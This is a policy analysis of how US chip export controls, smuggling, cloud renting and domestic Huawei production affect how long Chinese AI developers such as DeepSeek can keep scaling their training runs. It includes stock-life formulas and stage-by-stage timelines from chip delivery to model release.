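The H20s still help, since they can serve users and leave the faster chips free for training. Sources disagree about how well they do this. Nikkei Asia puts the H20's inference capacity at only a fifth of the H100's, while the Institute for Progress says the H20 is 20 per cent faster than the H100. Somala, who agrees with the Institute, explains that a model writing a long answer spends much of its time fetching data from memory. The H20 has more memory than the H100 and reads it faster. Developers also now use inference to produce training data and to improve models by trial and error, so counting the H20 at 15 per cent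 of an H100 probably understates its value in building a model.

**Chips that are busy or scattered.** A firm with many users cannot stop serving them for the length of a training run. Its chips may also be spread across several sites. Somala cites An Lin, a researcher at Alibaba Cloud, who said that many of China's claimed clusters of 10,000 GPUs were disconnected groups in different locations or of different GPU models. Such groups can serve users but are poorly suited to a single large run, so a national or company chip total overstates S.

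CSIS cites an Epoch AI estimate that each year better algorithms alone triple what developers can get from a given amount of compute. A developer that relied entirely on this gain instead of larger training runs would have a g of 1, and the formula would set no limit on how long its chips last. Its models would still improve, but it would probably fall further behind American firms, which make the same gains while adding chips.

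The table applies the formula to DeepSeek under several of these conditions. The dates are counted from December 2024 and show when the stock becomes too small. A weaker model would appear later.

| Assumption | Chips available (S) | Last run (N) | Yearly growth (g) | Stock life | Outgrown |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole reported stock | 50,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 2.0 years | December 2026 |
| Half free for one run | 25,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 1.6 years | mid-2026 |
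| Slower growth | 50,000 | 2,000 | 3 | 2.9 years | late 2027 |
| Longer runs each year | 50,000 | 2,000 | 3.6 | 2.5 years | mid-2027 |
| Stock in H100-equivalents | 24,500 | 2,000 | 5 | 1.6 years | mid-2026 |
| H800s only | 10,000 | 2,000 | 5 | 1.0 year | December 2025 |
| Run the size of Llama 3.1 | 50,000 | 16,384 | 5 | 0.7 years | autumn 2025 |

### How long the chips themselves last

Developers may also stop using a chip because newer ones are much better, or because it breaks. Epoch AI measured how long each commercial chip design stayed at the frontier, from the chip's release to the publication of the last model trained on it that was among the ten largest by training compute when it appeared. It left out designs that developers had used for such a model within the previous seven months, since they might do so again. For the five remaining designs from Nvidia's V100 onwards, the median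 was 3.9 years and the range was 2.3 to 4.5 years. Seven older designs had a median of 2.6 years.

The H100 reached the market in the third quarter of 2022. If it followed the same pattern, the last frontier training run on it would appear around mid-2026, or at the extremes in late 2024 or early 2027. The H800 is nearly the same chip, so a similar estimate would apply, but the pattern comes from only five designs. The H800 may also stay in use longer in China, because the developers behind these figures could mostly replace their chips with better ones whenever they chose, while a Chinese laboratory that cannot buy the successor has more reason to keep an old chip.

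Physical failure matters less to how long the chips last. Epoch AI's *Hardware failures won't limit AI scaling* estimates that an H100 fails once every 50,000 hours of use, or about six years. The estimate comes from Meta's Llama 3.1 run, which had 419 interruptions over 54 days on 16,384 chips. Tom's Hardware attributes only 148 of these to the GPUs, so the chips fail less often than once every 50,000 hours.

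Even if every one of those interruptions had destroyed an irreplaceable chip, DeepSeek's stock life in the basic example would fall only from 2.0 to 1.8 years, because the runs it wants grow much faster than its chips fail. Tom's Hardware reports a more pessimistic estimate from an unnamed Google chip architect that a data-centre GPU in heavy use lasts one to three years. An average chip life of two years would reduce the stock life in the example to about 1.5 years.

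The American supercomputer Summit provides some evidence against the harsher figure. It ran more than 27,000 V100s from 2018 to 2024, and the blogger Sean Goedecke found no sign that its operators had to replace them all. The comparison is imperfect because AI companies may work their chips harder than a public research computer does. Even so, most chips bought in 2023 could still be working at the end of 2026, and firms that needed better chips for training could use the older ones to serve customers.

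### Platforms and smaller laboratories

The platforms entered December 2026 with far more chips than the start-ups, although nobody has published a reliable count. The Hindustan Times reports that Alibaba, Tencent and ByteDance "are believed to have amassed large stockpiles" of advanced Nvidia chips. ByteDance reportedly spent 85 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2025, according to Tom's Hardware, but that total does not show which chips it bought or whether they are in China. TechRepublic's *ByteDance, Tencent Receive 20,000 Nvidia H200 Shipments Under Relaxed Beijing Rules* (2026) reported that the two companies each received about 10,000 H200s in August 2026, so Beijing's block on that chip was not complete. By November, Nvidia had stopped shipping it, according to CNA's *Chinese tech firms fear AI hits from US curbs after Nvidia fallout*.

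Firms can also buy chips from each other's stockpiles. In April 2025 the South China Morning Post carried a report that Tencent and Alibaba were buying Nvidia chips from ByteDance's stockpile. Such purchases can make the buyer's supply last longer, and a well-funded company can probably buy more chips this way than a start-up can.

As a made-up example, suppose a platform can free 100,000 H100-equivalents for one training run, a small laboratory can free 4,000, and each used 2,000 for its last run. If both want their runs to be five times larger every year, the platform's stock lasts 2.4 years and the laboratory's lasts about five months.

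A laboratory that rents most of its computing has almost no chips of its own. It loses access when its contract ends, and the only delay is any notice period the rule allows. The remote-access rule should therefore affect such firms much sooner than the earlier sales bans affected firms with full data centres.

Two weeks after the rule took effect, Reuters reported that the start-up Z.ai had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model (*Tencent, Alibaba, and ByteDance shift Nvidia budgets to domestic chips*, The Straits Times). Another start-up, Moonshot AI, warned that losing overseas computing could stretch the time between its major releases from six months to more than a year. The Hindustan Times lists DeepSeek and MiniMax as similarly exposed. High-Flyer's 10,000 A100s were among the largest holdings in China in 2022, but they amount to only about 3,000 H100-equivalents.

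The start-ups also have less money to wait out a shortage. They are unprofitable and need new models to attract investors, whereas Alibaba and Tencent can fund their models from other businesses. But the platforms still need new chips despite their stockpiles. Tencent had planned to spend at least 30 billion yuan on Nvidia chips in 2027, which suggests its existing chips were not enough. Its president, Martin Lau, told investors in November that the new rule would probably delay the next versions of its models. These are the companies' own forecasts, made within weeks of the rule, and they have a reason to blame it in advance in case their next models disappoint.

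## Chips obtained after each rule

Chinese firms have kept getting chips after every rule. They have smuggled them, rented them abroad, lawfully bought weaker ones and ordered more from Chinese manufacturers. The stock-life formula leaves out these chips because it assumes that a firm gets no new ones once sales stop.

### Delay and leakage

Some defenders of the export rules say the effect has not shown yet because Chinese developers are still using old stocks of chips, which will eventually run out. Others point to smuggled or rented chips. That supply can continue indefinitely, so waiting brings the effect no closer unless the supply shrinks or someone stops it. Their argument is a complaint about enforcement or about gaps in the rules.

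The formula can include an inflow. If a firm's chips multiply s-fold each year, and the runs it wants still multiply g-fold, the stock life is

t = ln(S/N) / ln(g/s)

A firm that has 25 times as many chips as its last run used, and wants runs five times larger each year, outgrows its chips in two years if it gets no more. If its holdings double every year, it outgrows them in three and a half years, and if they also grow fivefold, it never does. If it instead adds as many chips each year as it started with, its chips last only 2.8 years, because the same delivery covers a smaller part of each larger run.

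Fernholz reports in *Export-banned Nvidia chips are behind China's most powerful AI models* that Will DePue, a former OpenAI researcher, examined the published weights (the internal numbers) of models from four Chinese firms. He found traces of training on Nvidia's Blackwell chips in models including Moonshot's K3 and DeepSeek's V4. Blackwell, the generation after the H100 and H200, began shipping only at the end of 2024, and the United States has never allowed its sale to China. The finding is evidence that Chinese laboratories are no longer relying only on chips they bought in 2023. It does not prove smuggling, because it rests on one researcher's analysis and the chips may have been in a data centre abroad.

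### Smuggled chips

Smuggling became a large source of chips in 2024. *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), from the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, estimated that between 10,000 and several hundred thousand smuggled chips reached China in 2024, with a median of about 140,000. At the median, smuggled chips made up about 10 per cent of the training compute China acquired that year.

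The figure of 660,000 H100-equivalents by the end of 2025 comes from Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026). Epoch AI estimated it in two ways. The first adds up the chips that indictments and press investigations allege went missing, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and scales up the total on the assumption that investigators detect about a quarter of the traffic. This gives a median of 530,000. The second multiplies the number of sellers on China's grey market by the volume each handles, and gives a median of 700,000. The two roughly agree, but Epoch AI based its detection rate partly on figures for tax evasion and corporate fraud, and thinks the true rate could be anywhere from 10 to 80 per cent. That uncertainty is the main reason its range is so wide, from 290,000 to 1.6 million.

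Epoch AI estimates that 159,000 H100-equivalents were smuggled into China in 2024 and 480,000 in 2025. The number of chips rose by only about two-thirds, but many of the 2025 chips were Blackwells, which are much faster. If smuggled chips made up a third of China's total at the end of 2025, as Epoch AI's median estimate implies, an average firm would have outgrown its chips about three months earlier without them. The difference would be larger for the firms that bought most of the smuggled chips.

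SemiAnalysis's estimate is much higher. *No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) reports that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips, measured by the electricity they draw, had ended up in China. Tom's Hardware's *Mass smuggling of Nvidia AI GPUs could be the underlying cause* calculates that this would be about 2.1 million H200s or 1.5 million Blackwell B200s. That is between 2.1 and 3.8 million H100-equivalents, if a B200 does the work of two and a half H100s. Tom's Hardware used only the chips' rated power, so the numbers would be lower if SemiAnalysis also counted servers and cooling. SemiAnalysis's estimate also runs to late 2026, almost a year later than Epoch AI's.

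SemiAnalysis keeps most of its data private, but its public evidence comes from trade statistics. China records far more server imports from Taiwan than Taiwan records exporting to China, because China counts by country of origin and Taiwan by first destination. Nanos and colleagues value the suspicious trade at about $11 billion or more in 2026. Epoch AI values $2.5 billion of allegedly diverted servers at about 141,000 H100-equivalents, and at that ratio $11 billion would buy about 620,000. The public evidence therefore suggests a somewhat larger inflow in 2026 than in 2025, but is not enough on its own to support a total of two million or more. The customs category also includes ordinary servers. Epoch AI found a similar but smaller discrepancy for 2024 and 2025, when China recorded $3.8 billion of servers from Malaysia and Malaysia recorded exporting only $0.6 billion.

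The inflow of smuggled chips may now be falling. The Hindustan Times reports that on 30 November Nvidia announced it had deployed technology to track where its chips are, and Nanos and colleagues cite a report that the company told its manufacturing partners to stop shipping AI servers to four South-East Asian countries. But the chips already smuggled would remain in China. If smuggling stopped completely in December 2026, a buyer with 25 times the chips used in its last run, and no other source, would have enough until the end of 2028, so the rules would constrain it only after a delay.

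### Rented chips

Developers cannot stockpile rented computing, so closing this route works faster. Rented computing is also the hardest to count, because providers do not publish who their customers are. In *How much US compute is China renting from the cloud?*, King (2026) estimated between 670,000 and 9 million H100-equivalents. The upper limit is all the computing power left to rent after the American laboratories had taken theirs, and King thinks the true figure is close to the lower limit. ChinaTalk estimated about a million in April 2026, with a range of 600,000 to 1.8 million.

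More recent estimates are similar in size. The Institute for Progress estimates that remote access provides nearly a quarter of China's AI computing and smuggled chips another fifth, according to the Hindustan Times. ChinaTalk's *Remote Access Buys Six Months of AI Lead*, published after the November 2026 rule, puts the share from remote access at a fifth. That share rises to a third, or about 1.2 million H100-equivalents, when counting only compute suitable for training the most advanced models, because rented chips are newer and sit in larger clusters. In April, ChinaTalk had put the share of all compute at more than a third, but it has since changed its model, so the fall does not show that Chinese firms were renting less. Sites in Johor, Malaysia, and Batam, Indonesia, that probably serve Chinese tenants added about 700,000 H100-equivalents between January and October 2026.

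Before the November rule, the Institute for Progress forecast that the compute available to China would grow from 4.6 million H100-equivalents in autumn 2026 to 8.8 million in 2027, according to ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака*, a Russian report on the institute's study. Rented compute would rise from 1 million to 2.8 million, providing over two-fifths of the increase. The study recommended tighter limits on cloud access, so the forecast presumably assumed that limits would not be tightened.

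The table uses these figures to show how renting affects the example firm, assuming that its chip supply grows at the same rate as the country's and that this growth continues.

| Supply in the following year | Yearly growth in chips (s) | Stock life |
|---|---|---|
| All routes stay open (8.8 million) | 1.9 | 3.3 years |
| Renting stays at 1 million (7.0 million) | 1.5 | 2.7 years |
| Renting ends (6.0 million) | 1.3 | 2.4 years |
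| No new chips from any route | 1.0 | 2.0 years |

Ending all renting would bring the shortage forward by almost a year for such a firm, and freezing renting at its present level would bring it forward by about seven months. These are averages, and firms that rent most of their computing will be affected much sooner. Lin Feng's *US Curbs On Overseas Computing Could Delay Flagship Chinese SI Models* cites a Reuters source who said the rule could push Z.ai's GLM-5.5, expected in November 2026, into the first quarter of 2027 or later.

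ChinaTalk instead estimates how many months the rule sets back the growth of Chinese firms' compute, counting only clusters of more than 2,000 chips. For every 10 percentage points of China's rented compute that the rule stops, it estimates a delay of a little over a month by the end of 2028. At that rate, the rule would have to stop more than half of all renting to cause the six-month delay in ChinaTalk's title, and stopping all of it would cause a delay of ten months or more.

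The rule's effect depends heavily on enforcement. The company DayOne runs the two largest Johor sites and gets 69 per cent of its revenue from a customer that ChinaTalk takes to be ByteDance. If BIS accepted that the chips there run only recommender systems, which the rule exempts, a large part of the rented compute could remain. But supply began to shrink before anyone had enforced the rule. According to ChinaTalk, Oracle pulled out of a deal in early November that would reportedly have given Tencent the use of 100,000 chips for five years. BIS also returned, without acting on them, applications from ByteDance and Alibaba to install 1.12 million H200s in their own data centres in Malaysia, Indonesia and Thailand. Approval would have roughly doubled the compute Chinese firms use abroad.

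### Licensed sales

Nvidia could sell the H20 to China without a licence until April 2025, but it has always needed one for the H200. Feith (2026) testified to the US Senate in *AI and the American Dream* that China had received no H200s by April 2026, although BIS had eased its licence review in January. The only deliveries with public figures are the roughly 20,000 H200s that ByteDance and Tencent received in August. The Hindustan Times reports that a large number of H200s are said to be stockpiled in Hong Kong and could be let into China to ease the shortage.

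Known deliveries of licensed H200s so far are about 3 per cent of what Erich Grunewald, who worked on the CNAS estimate, forecast for 2026. Grunewald expected China to acquire about 320,000 B300-equivalents that year, with a range of 150,000 to 600,000. That is about 1.1 million H100-equivalents, since a B300 has about 3.4 times the processing performance of an H100. Grunewald expected licensed H200s to make up 60 per cent of the total, or roughly 650,000.

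Even if US rules stayed the same, Beijing could quickly delay the shortage by allowing imports of the H200s that Washington has licensed. King writes that the licences reportedly cap sales at 75,000 H200s per customer. A firm with DeepSeek's reported stock of about 24,500 H100-equivalents would have about four times as much compute if it bought that many. If its last training run used 2,000 chips and it wanted runs to grow fivefold a year, its stock would last 2.4 years instead of 1.6.

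Licensed sales might also slow Chinese chipmakers by taking their customers, which is presumably why Beijing resists the sales. Institute for Progress' *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China* argues instead that Huawei's peak output will fall well short of Chinese demand, so American chips would add to China's total supply and do little to slow its move towards self-sufficiency. That argument is persuasive as long as factory capacity, rather than orders, limits Huawei's production.

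### Chips made in China

Huawei supplies most of China's domestic AI chips. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 Ascend AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips would have the computing power of 880,000 Nvidia H100s, which is less than 4 per cent of the compute Nvidia will ship that year. The Ascend 950, Huawei's main new chip, has about half the computing power of an H100, which dates from 2022.

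Part of this supply came from stocks too. SemiAnalysis' *Huawei Ascend Production Ramp* reports that Huawei obtained more than 2.9 million chip dies, the bare pieces of silicon, from the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC in breach of the controls, and that Huawei's output in 2024 and 2025 would have been much lower without them. Epoch AI also estimates that about 430,000 of the chips Huawei makes in 2026 will use foreign memory that it stockpiled by the end of 2024 or smuggled in 2025. Those chips equal about 330,000 H100s at ChinaTalk's conversion rate, over a third of Huawei's output that year. Epoch AI expects the memory stocks to run out by the end of 2026, so the December 2024 memory rule would have its full effect in 2027, about a year later than CSIS's figures suggested.

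After that, Huawei will depend on Chinese memory and factories. The memory maker CXMT has begun producing HBM3, the generation that South Korean firms first shipped in 2022, but the Hindustan Times reports that only a fifth of its output is usable. Because of the shortage, Huawei is fitting half of its 2026 chips with slower ordinary memory, which makes them better suited to reading a user's request than to writing the answer. SMIC, which makes Huawei's processors, cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines. Epoch AI expects SMIC to get no further than the equivalent of a 5-nanometre process before the end of the decade, and its transistors to stay about half as dense as TSMC's.

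Forecasts therefore have Huawei's output falling relative to America's, even though it is rising in absolute terms. Epoch AI thinks it could stay at around 1 per cent of Nvidia's through 2028 if Huawei used only Chinese high-bandwidth memory. Even if Huawei smuggled in ten times China's domestic supply of that memory in 2028, its output would reach only about 11 per cent of Nvidia's. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumed that Huawei would make four million chips in 2027, and still found its share falling from 5 per cent in 2025 to 2 per cent in 2027. The Institute for Progress's estimate of Huawei's output in 2026, which Feith cites, is lower than Epoch AI's, at 62,000 to 160,000 B300-equivalents, or about 210,000 to 540,000 H100-equivalents. The two organisations have nearly the same figure for American output, so they disagree about how many chips Huawei can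 make and how good those chips are.

The bank UBS forecasts that Chinese makers could supply nearly 90 per cent of China's AI processors in 2028, up from 40 per cent in 2025, according to the Hindustan Times. This is a share of the processors China gets, so it rises when foreign supply falls, even if Chinese production stays the same. The Institute for Progress expects American-designed chips to provide about 65 per cent of the compute available to China in 2027, but it also counts chips that Chinese firms already own or rent abroad, so the two forecasts could both turn out right.

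### Why the totals differ

| What the estimate covers | Date | Millions of H100-equivalents |
|---|---|---|
| Chips in China | End of 2025 | About 2 |
| Chips in China or rented abroad | April 2026 | 2.8 (range 1.8 to 4.8) |
| Chips in China or rented abroad | Autumn 2026 | 4.6 |
| Chips in China or rented abroad | November 2026 | About 6 |
| Chips acquired during 2026, without renting | Forecast for the year | 1.1 (range 0.5 to 2.0) |

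The first two estimates are closer than they look because only ChinaTalk's includes rented chips. Without them, its April figure falls from 2.8 million to 1.8 million, close to Epoch AI's figure of about 2 million. The 1.8 million consists of about 460,000 legal imports, 450,000 smuggled chips and 900,000 domestic ones. Grunewald's forecast is much smaller because it covers one year's new supply.

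The Institute for Progress's estimate of 4.6 million came about half a year after ChinaTalk's 2.8 million, which relied mostly on 2025 data. Huawei's output in 2026, the new rented sites and another year of smuggling could account for most of the difference. The 6 million is inferred from ChinaTalk's November figures, which put rented chips at 1.2 million H100-equivalents, a fifth of the total. The two autumn estimates of rented chips are close, so the totals differ mainly in the number of chips inside China.

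ChinaTalk also estimated the total from the demand side, by adding up the computing work that Chinese AI services and training runs require. This again gave 2.8 million, assuming that China uses 20 per cent of its installed computing power at any moment. Assuming 30 per cent gives 1.9 million, and assuming 10 per cent gives 5.6 million. ChinaTalk thought anything in that range possible, so this method cannot be used to tell which of the totals is right.

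The estimates agree better on growth. Global Times' *China's intelligent computing power projected to soar 87.9% in 2026* reports a forecast by the research company IDC and Inspur, a Chinese server maker. The forecast measures computing power in a different unit, but its growth rate for 2026 is close to the 91 per cent that the Institute for Progress expects for 2027. IDC and Inspur expect growth to average about 50 per cent a year from 2025 to 2030. All these rates are far below the four- to sixfold yearly growth in the compute of frontier training runs. If the estimates are right, routes that stay open only delay the point at which Chinese firms need more chips than they have, unless they settle for smaller runs.

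### When Chinese supply could end the effect

The lag argument has a time limit because China's domestic chip supply is growing. If the shortage arrives late enough, Chinese chips may already have filled it, and the weaker models that defenders of the rules expect would never appear. In the DeepSeek example, counted from December 2024, the firm would outgrow its chips in December 2026 if it got no more. If its holdings had grown 1.9-fold a year, it would outgrow them in the spring of 2028, and the weaker model would follow later still. Under the UBS forecast, Chinese makers would by then be supplying almost all the processors China gets.

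Whether that would count as recovery depends on what Chinese developers need. If they have to match American totals, recovery is a long way off. Epoch AI expects Huawei's chips to trail Nvidia's by three to four years until at least 2030. Huawei's main hope of catching up without better chipmaking machines is to stack a chip's processing layers, and its first Ascend chip to do so is not due until 2030. If matching American totals is the standard, an effect that began in 2028 would still have time to show.

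CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* argues that what matters is whether China can gather enough chips for at least one laboratory to match American capabilities, rather than how many chips it has nationally. CSIS found evidence that China could match the largest American training runs of the time, which used around 100,000 GPUs. Huawei's output for 2026 would fill almost nine clusters of 100,000 H100-equivalents. Frontier runs keep growing, so a cluster of that size may soon be too small, but a government willing to favour one laboratory could postpone a shortage there for years by leaving others with fewer chips.

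Developers may have enough chips and still be unable to train models on them. CNAS found that of 22 notable models developed entirely in China by 2025, only two had used Chinese chips for training. Huawei's software is also much less mature than Nvidia's, which lowers the performance developers get in practice. Training on Chinese chips may be becoming more common. The Hindustan Times reports that the new restrictions will lead Alibaba to train its Qwen models increasingly on chips from its subsidiary T-Head. According to ServerNews, Huawei has also brought forward its Ascend 960DT training chip by three quarters, to the first quarter of 2027. Analysts cited by Lin expect Huawei's systems to fill part of the gap left by overseas computing in 2027, but they also expect Chinese models to fall further behind American ones before then.

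## From delivered chips to a released model

A developer that receives chips still has to install them, train a model on them and prepare the model for release. A cut in supply can take as long as these steps to show in released models. Chips delivered the day before a ban may still be going into racks months later, and the models trained on them come out after that.

### How long each stage takes

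Installing chips is quick when the building and its electricity supply are ready. In October 2024 Nvidia said that xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, had built a cluster of 100,000 H100s in Memphis in 122 days and had started training on it 19 days after the first rack arrived. xAI used an existing factory, and a new site takes longer. Oracle's data centre for OpenAI in Abilene, Texas, began construction in June 2024 and received its first racks of Nvidia GB200s about a year later. Comparable figures for individual Chinese clusters are scarce.

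Engineers then look for faulty chips and cables, and test the training software and the model's design in smaller runs. This work can continue after the main run starts. Meta's Llama 3.1 run, for example, stopped about once every three hours. Developers seldom publish how long trial runs take. DeepSeek shortened its own by reusing parts of its earlier design. According to the *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024), the company had already tested V3's basic architecture in its previous model, V2, released in May 2024.

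Pre-training, the main training run, has the best public figures of any stage. DeepSeek trained V3 on 14.8 trillion tokens (short pieces of text). Each trillion took 3.7 days on its 2,048 H800s, for a total of about 54 days. The run was unusually smooth, and the engineers never had to return to an earlier saved version of the model.

Post-training teaches the model to follow instructions and to reason. Teaching V3 to handle longer texts took about two and a half days of the cluster's time, and post-training took only about two and a half hours. These figures exclude the time staff spent examining results between runs. V4 went through a longer sequence. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the company trained separate specialist models for fields such as mathematics and coding, then trained a single model to imitate all of them.

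Safety testing and product work vary most in length, because the developer largely decides how long to spend on them. OpenAI finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and released it in March 2023, after about seven months of testing and adjustment. Musk announced in early September 2024 that xAI's Memphis cluster was online, and xAI released Grok 3, trained there, in February 2025. xAI therefore went from a working cluster to a released model in less than six months.

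Some of this work overlaps. A company can design its next model and collect the training data while its data centre is being built, and it can test a model for safety while post-training continues. V3's post-training used a version of R1, which DeepSeek did not release until the following month. Other steps must happen in sequence, because the main training run needs most of the cluster in place and the last round of post-training needs the model that the main run produces.

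### Waiting for the American side

Divergence requires American models to pull ahead, so a chip shortage in China cannot produce it alone. In 2023 and 2024 the best chip American developers could use in large numbers was the H100. The H800 was nearly as good for training, so a Chinese laboratory with H800s was behind its American rivals mainly in the number of chips it had. American firms could gain an advantage in chip quality only by moving to Blackwell, which began shipping at the end of 2024 and which Nvidia could not sell in China.

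A new chip generation takes a long time to reach released models. The H100 went on sale in the third quarter of 2022, but Meta did not release Llama 3.1, which it trained on H100s, until July 2024. Blackwell chips went into use faster at Abilene. OpenAI reported in July 2025, little more than half a year after the first shipments, that early training work was under way there. Any model trained at the site still had to go through the remaining stages before release.

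Xu (2024) linked the widening to Blackwell in *The US-China AI Gap Widens in 2026*, a post published on the technology newsletter Interconnected in October 2024, shortly before the chips began shipping. The durations above support the timing, since a developer that received its chips in early 2025 and spent most of a year installing them would have released its first Blackwell models in 2026. But the forecast also depended on Chinese developers not having Blackwells, and the evidence on DeepSeek's V4 suggests that some had them by then.

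The October 2023 rule could therefore have had its full effect on Chinese firms' chip purchases without producing any divergence in 2024. Defenders of the rules who count only the delays on the Chinese side will expect the effect too early.

### DeepSeek's V3

DeepSeek released V3 on 26 December 2024, 14 months after Nvidia had to stop selling the H800 to China, but that gap is not necessarily how long an export rule takes to affect a model.

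But V3's official training took only about 57 days, including the later stages, so it could have started as late as the end of October 2024, a year after the ban. DeepSeek already had its chips and spent that year releasing V2 and developing the methods that made V3 cheap to train. The training cluster also had only a fifth of the 10,000 H800s that SemiAnalysis believes the company had. As far as outsiders can tell, the ban had not yet limited the size of the run, so the 14 months mostly reflect how long DeepSeek's research took. V3 is therefore poor evidence that the ban had failed or of how long it would take to work.

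### DeepSeek's V4

DeepSeek released a preview of V4 on 24 April 2026, 16 months after V3. It did not disclose which processors it had used for training, according to Gizchina's *deepseek v4 is here open source huawei compatible and priced to disrupt*. Some of the competing accounts of which processors it used are much better supported by their sources than others.

Problems with Chinese chips may explain part of the wait for DeepSeek's R2, the planned successor to R1. DeepSeek had reportedly hoped to release R2 in May 2025. In August 2025 the Financial Times reported, citing unnamed people, that the authorities had encouraged DeepSeek to train the model on Huawei's Ascend chips. It also reported that the company could not complete a successful run on them, even with Huawei engineers in its office, and went back to Nvidia chips for training. If the report is right, the attempt delayed R2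 by months. A failed run can add its whole length to the delay, since the developer has to start again.

Another account is that the Nvidia chips were smuggled. Bloomberg's *DeepSeek Has Used Banned Nvidia Chips, The Information Says* (2025) relayed a report, based on unnamed sources, that dealers had installed Blackwells in data centres abroad, waited for an inspection, then taken the machines apart and shipped them to China. A developer that gets its chips this way has to install them a second time. PhoneArena's *Is China's DeepSeek using smuggled GPUs to train its next-gen AI model?* (2025) puts the number of chips at 2,000 to 2,300. Nvidia called such smuggling "far-fetched", and PhoneArena reports that DeepSeek denied using Blackwells and said it was training on H800s and Huawei's Ascend 910C. According to The Decoder's *Google, OpenAI, and Anthropic are all bracing for Deepseek's next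 big release*, a senior Trump administration official, also unnamed, told Reuters early in 2026 that DeepSeek had trained its latest model on Blackwells believed to be in Inner Mongolia. The official would not say how DeepSeek had obtained them.

The best evidence is the analysis of published weights by Will DePue's research group, Unemployment Labs, which anyone can check. A developer begins training by filling a model with random numbers, and their pattern depends partly on how many processor cores the chip has. Traces of these numbers survive training. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers allege DeepSeek, Kimi, and other Chinese AI models were trained* gives the core counts as 132 for Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100 and H800, 148 for standalone Blackwells such as the B200, and 152 for the Blackwells in GB200 systems. According to Financial Express' *Nvidia’s export-restricted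 chips, China’s AI rise*, the method was right for all 24 test models, whose developers had named their hardware. DeepSeek's V3 matched Hopper. The smaller V4 model, Flash, matched the B200 or B300, and the larger one, Pro, matched the GB200 or GB300.

The group says the match "supports, without proving, the inference that Blackwell also performed the training" (quoted in The Vanguard USA's *Study Links Six Chinese AI Models to Nvidia Blackwell Chips*). The match also cannot establish where the chips were. If both the weight analysis and the smuggling report are right, the smuggled B200s could account for Flash but not for Pro. In that case, DeepSeek must also have had access to GB200 or GB300 systems, which it may have rented.

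Huawei says its chips did some of V4's training, according to Geo News' *DeepSeek unveils new AI model as China pushes for tech autonomy* (2026). This is compatible with the Blackwell finding, because DeepSeek could have used different chips for different stages. In June 2026 the Shenzhen government said that a cluster of 1,000 Ascend 910Cs had post-trained the full-size V4 (James, *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*, 2026). *SLAI T-Rex* (2026) also covers post-training of the V4 models on Ascend hardware. Post-training is less demanding on the chips than pre-training, at least by V3's figures, where it used less than 0.2 per cent of the computing. Feng (2026) noted in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China’s AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers were still struggling with training as a whole.

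The size of the V4 run matters more for the lag argument than the make of chip. The computing needed for a main run is roughly proportional to the number of tokens multiplied by the number of parameters (the model's internal numbers) active for each token. V4-Pro had 33 trillion tokens and 49 billion active parameters, against 14.8 trillion and 37 billion for V3, so its main run needed about three times as much computing. At V3's efficiency, the 10,000 H800s attributed to DeepSeek could have done that in about five weeks if they had all worked as one cluster. Blackwells made the run easier, and may have mattered more for experiments and post-training, but it looks like DeepSeek could have trained V4-Pro on its old stock.

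The same arithmetic gives a little over two months on 2,000 Blackwells, if each is as fast as two and a half H100s. Unemployment Labs estimated thousands of Blackwells for two to three months, though its researchers say they are not confident in their chip counts.

### The plan for V5

DeepSeek reportedly plans to train its next model on Huawei chips. The Chinese newspaper STAR Market Daily reported the plan on 3 November 2026, citing several unnamed industry sources, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek reportedly plans to train V5 model on Huawei Ascend chips* (2026). *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026) identifies the chip as the Ascend 950 and says full training on it could come in 2027. The newspaper's report appeared two weeks before the United States restricted renting, so the plan was not a response to that rule.

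The known joint work between DeepSeek and Huawei is much smaller in scale than a training run for a large model. In September DeepSeek said that the two companies had worked on a linked system of 128 Ascend 950s, tuning both the arithmetic and the communication between chips, according to Expansión's *DeepSeek y Huawei se alían para reducir la dependencia de Nvidia* (2026). Huawei expects developers to use such systems widely for training in 2027. Tech Buzz China's *The DeepSeek Leak and China’s AI Hardware Claims* discusses a leaked investor session in which DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, estimated that it takes about four Ascends to match one Blackwell. The article puts the ratio for the 950 at 4.5 to 5.1. At these ratios, the 128 chips would match about 25 to 32 Blackwells. Repeating the V4-Pro run in the same time would take 8,000 to 10,000 Ascend 950s, a tiny part of Huawei's expected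 output for 2026.

The reported failure of 2025 doesn't settle how V5 will go. DeepSeek trains in FP8, a number format that takes half the memory of the usual one. Tech Buzz China points out that the 950 handles FP8 directly and the older 910C does not, so the newer chip removes at least one obstacle. Engineers would still have to keep thousands of 950s working together for months. A second failure would delay V5 by more than the length of the training run, because DeepSeek would then have to find Nvidia chips, which have become harder to rent.

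### Adding up the stages

The total time depends on which chips the developer is waiting for. If it wants a bigger cluster for its next model, it still has to install the last chips delivered before a ban, and only a model trained after that comes wholly from the reduced supply. The table gives a range in months for each stage. The shortest and longest figures come from the cases above where possible. The longest main run is Epoch AI's nine-month limit on economic training. The typical figures and the allowance for trial runs are judgements.

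| Stage | Shortest | Typical | Longest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Installing the last chips delivered | 1 | 4 | 12 |
| Testing and trial runs before the main run | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| Main run | 2 | 3 | 9 |
| Later training, safety and product work | 1 | 3 | 7 |
| Total from the cut in supply | 4 | 12 | 31 |
| Total if the chips are already running | 3 | 8 | 19 |

Few developers would be slowest at every stage, so 31 months is an outer limit. xAI took six months to go from a working cluster to Grok 3, which is between the shortest and typical figures in the last row. If the typical figures hold, the H200s that ByteDance and Tencent received in August 2026 would first contribute to a released model around August 2027.

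The delay after a sales ban also includes the stock life. By the end of it, the old chips have long been in use, so the last row of the table applies. In the basic DeepSeek example, where the company outgrows its chips in December 2026, the first model trained under the shortage would appear in March 2027 at the earliest and typically around August.

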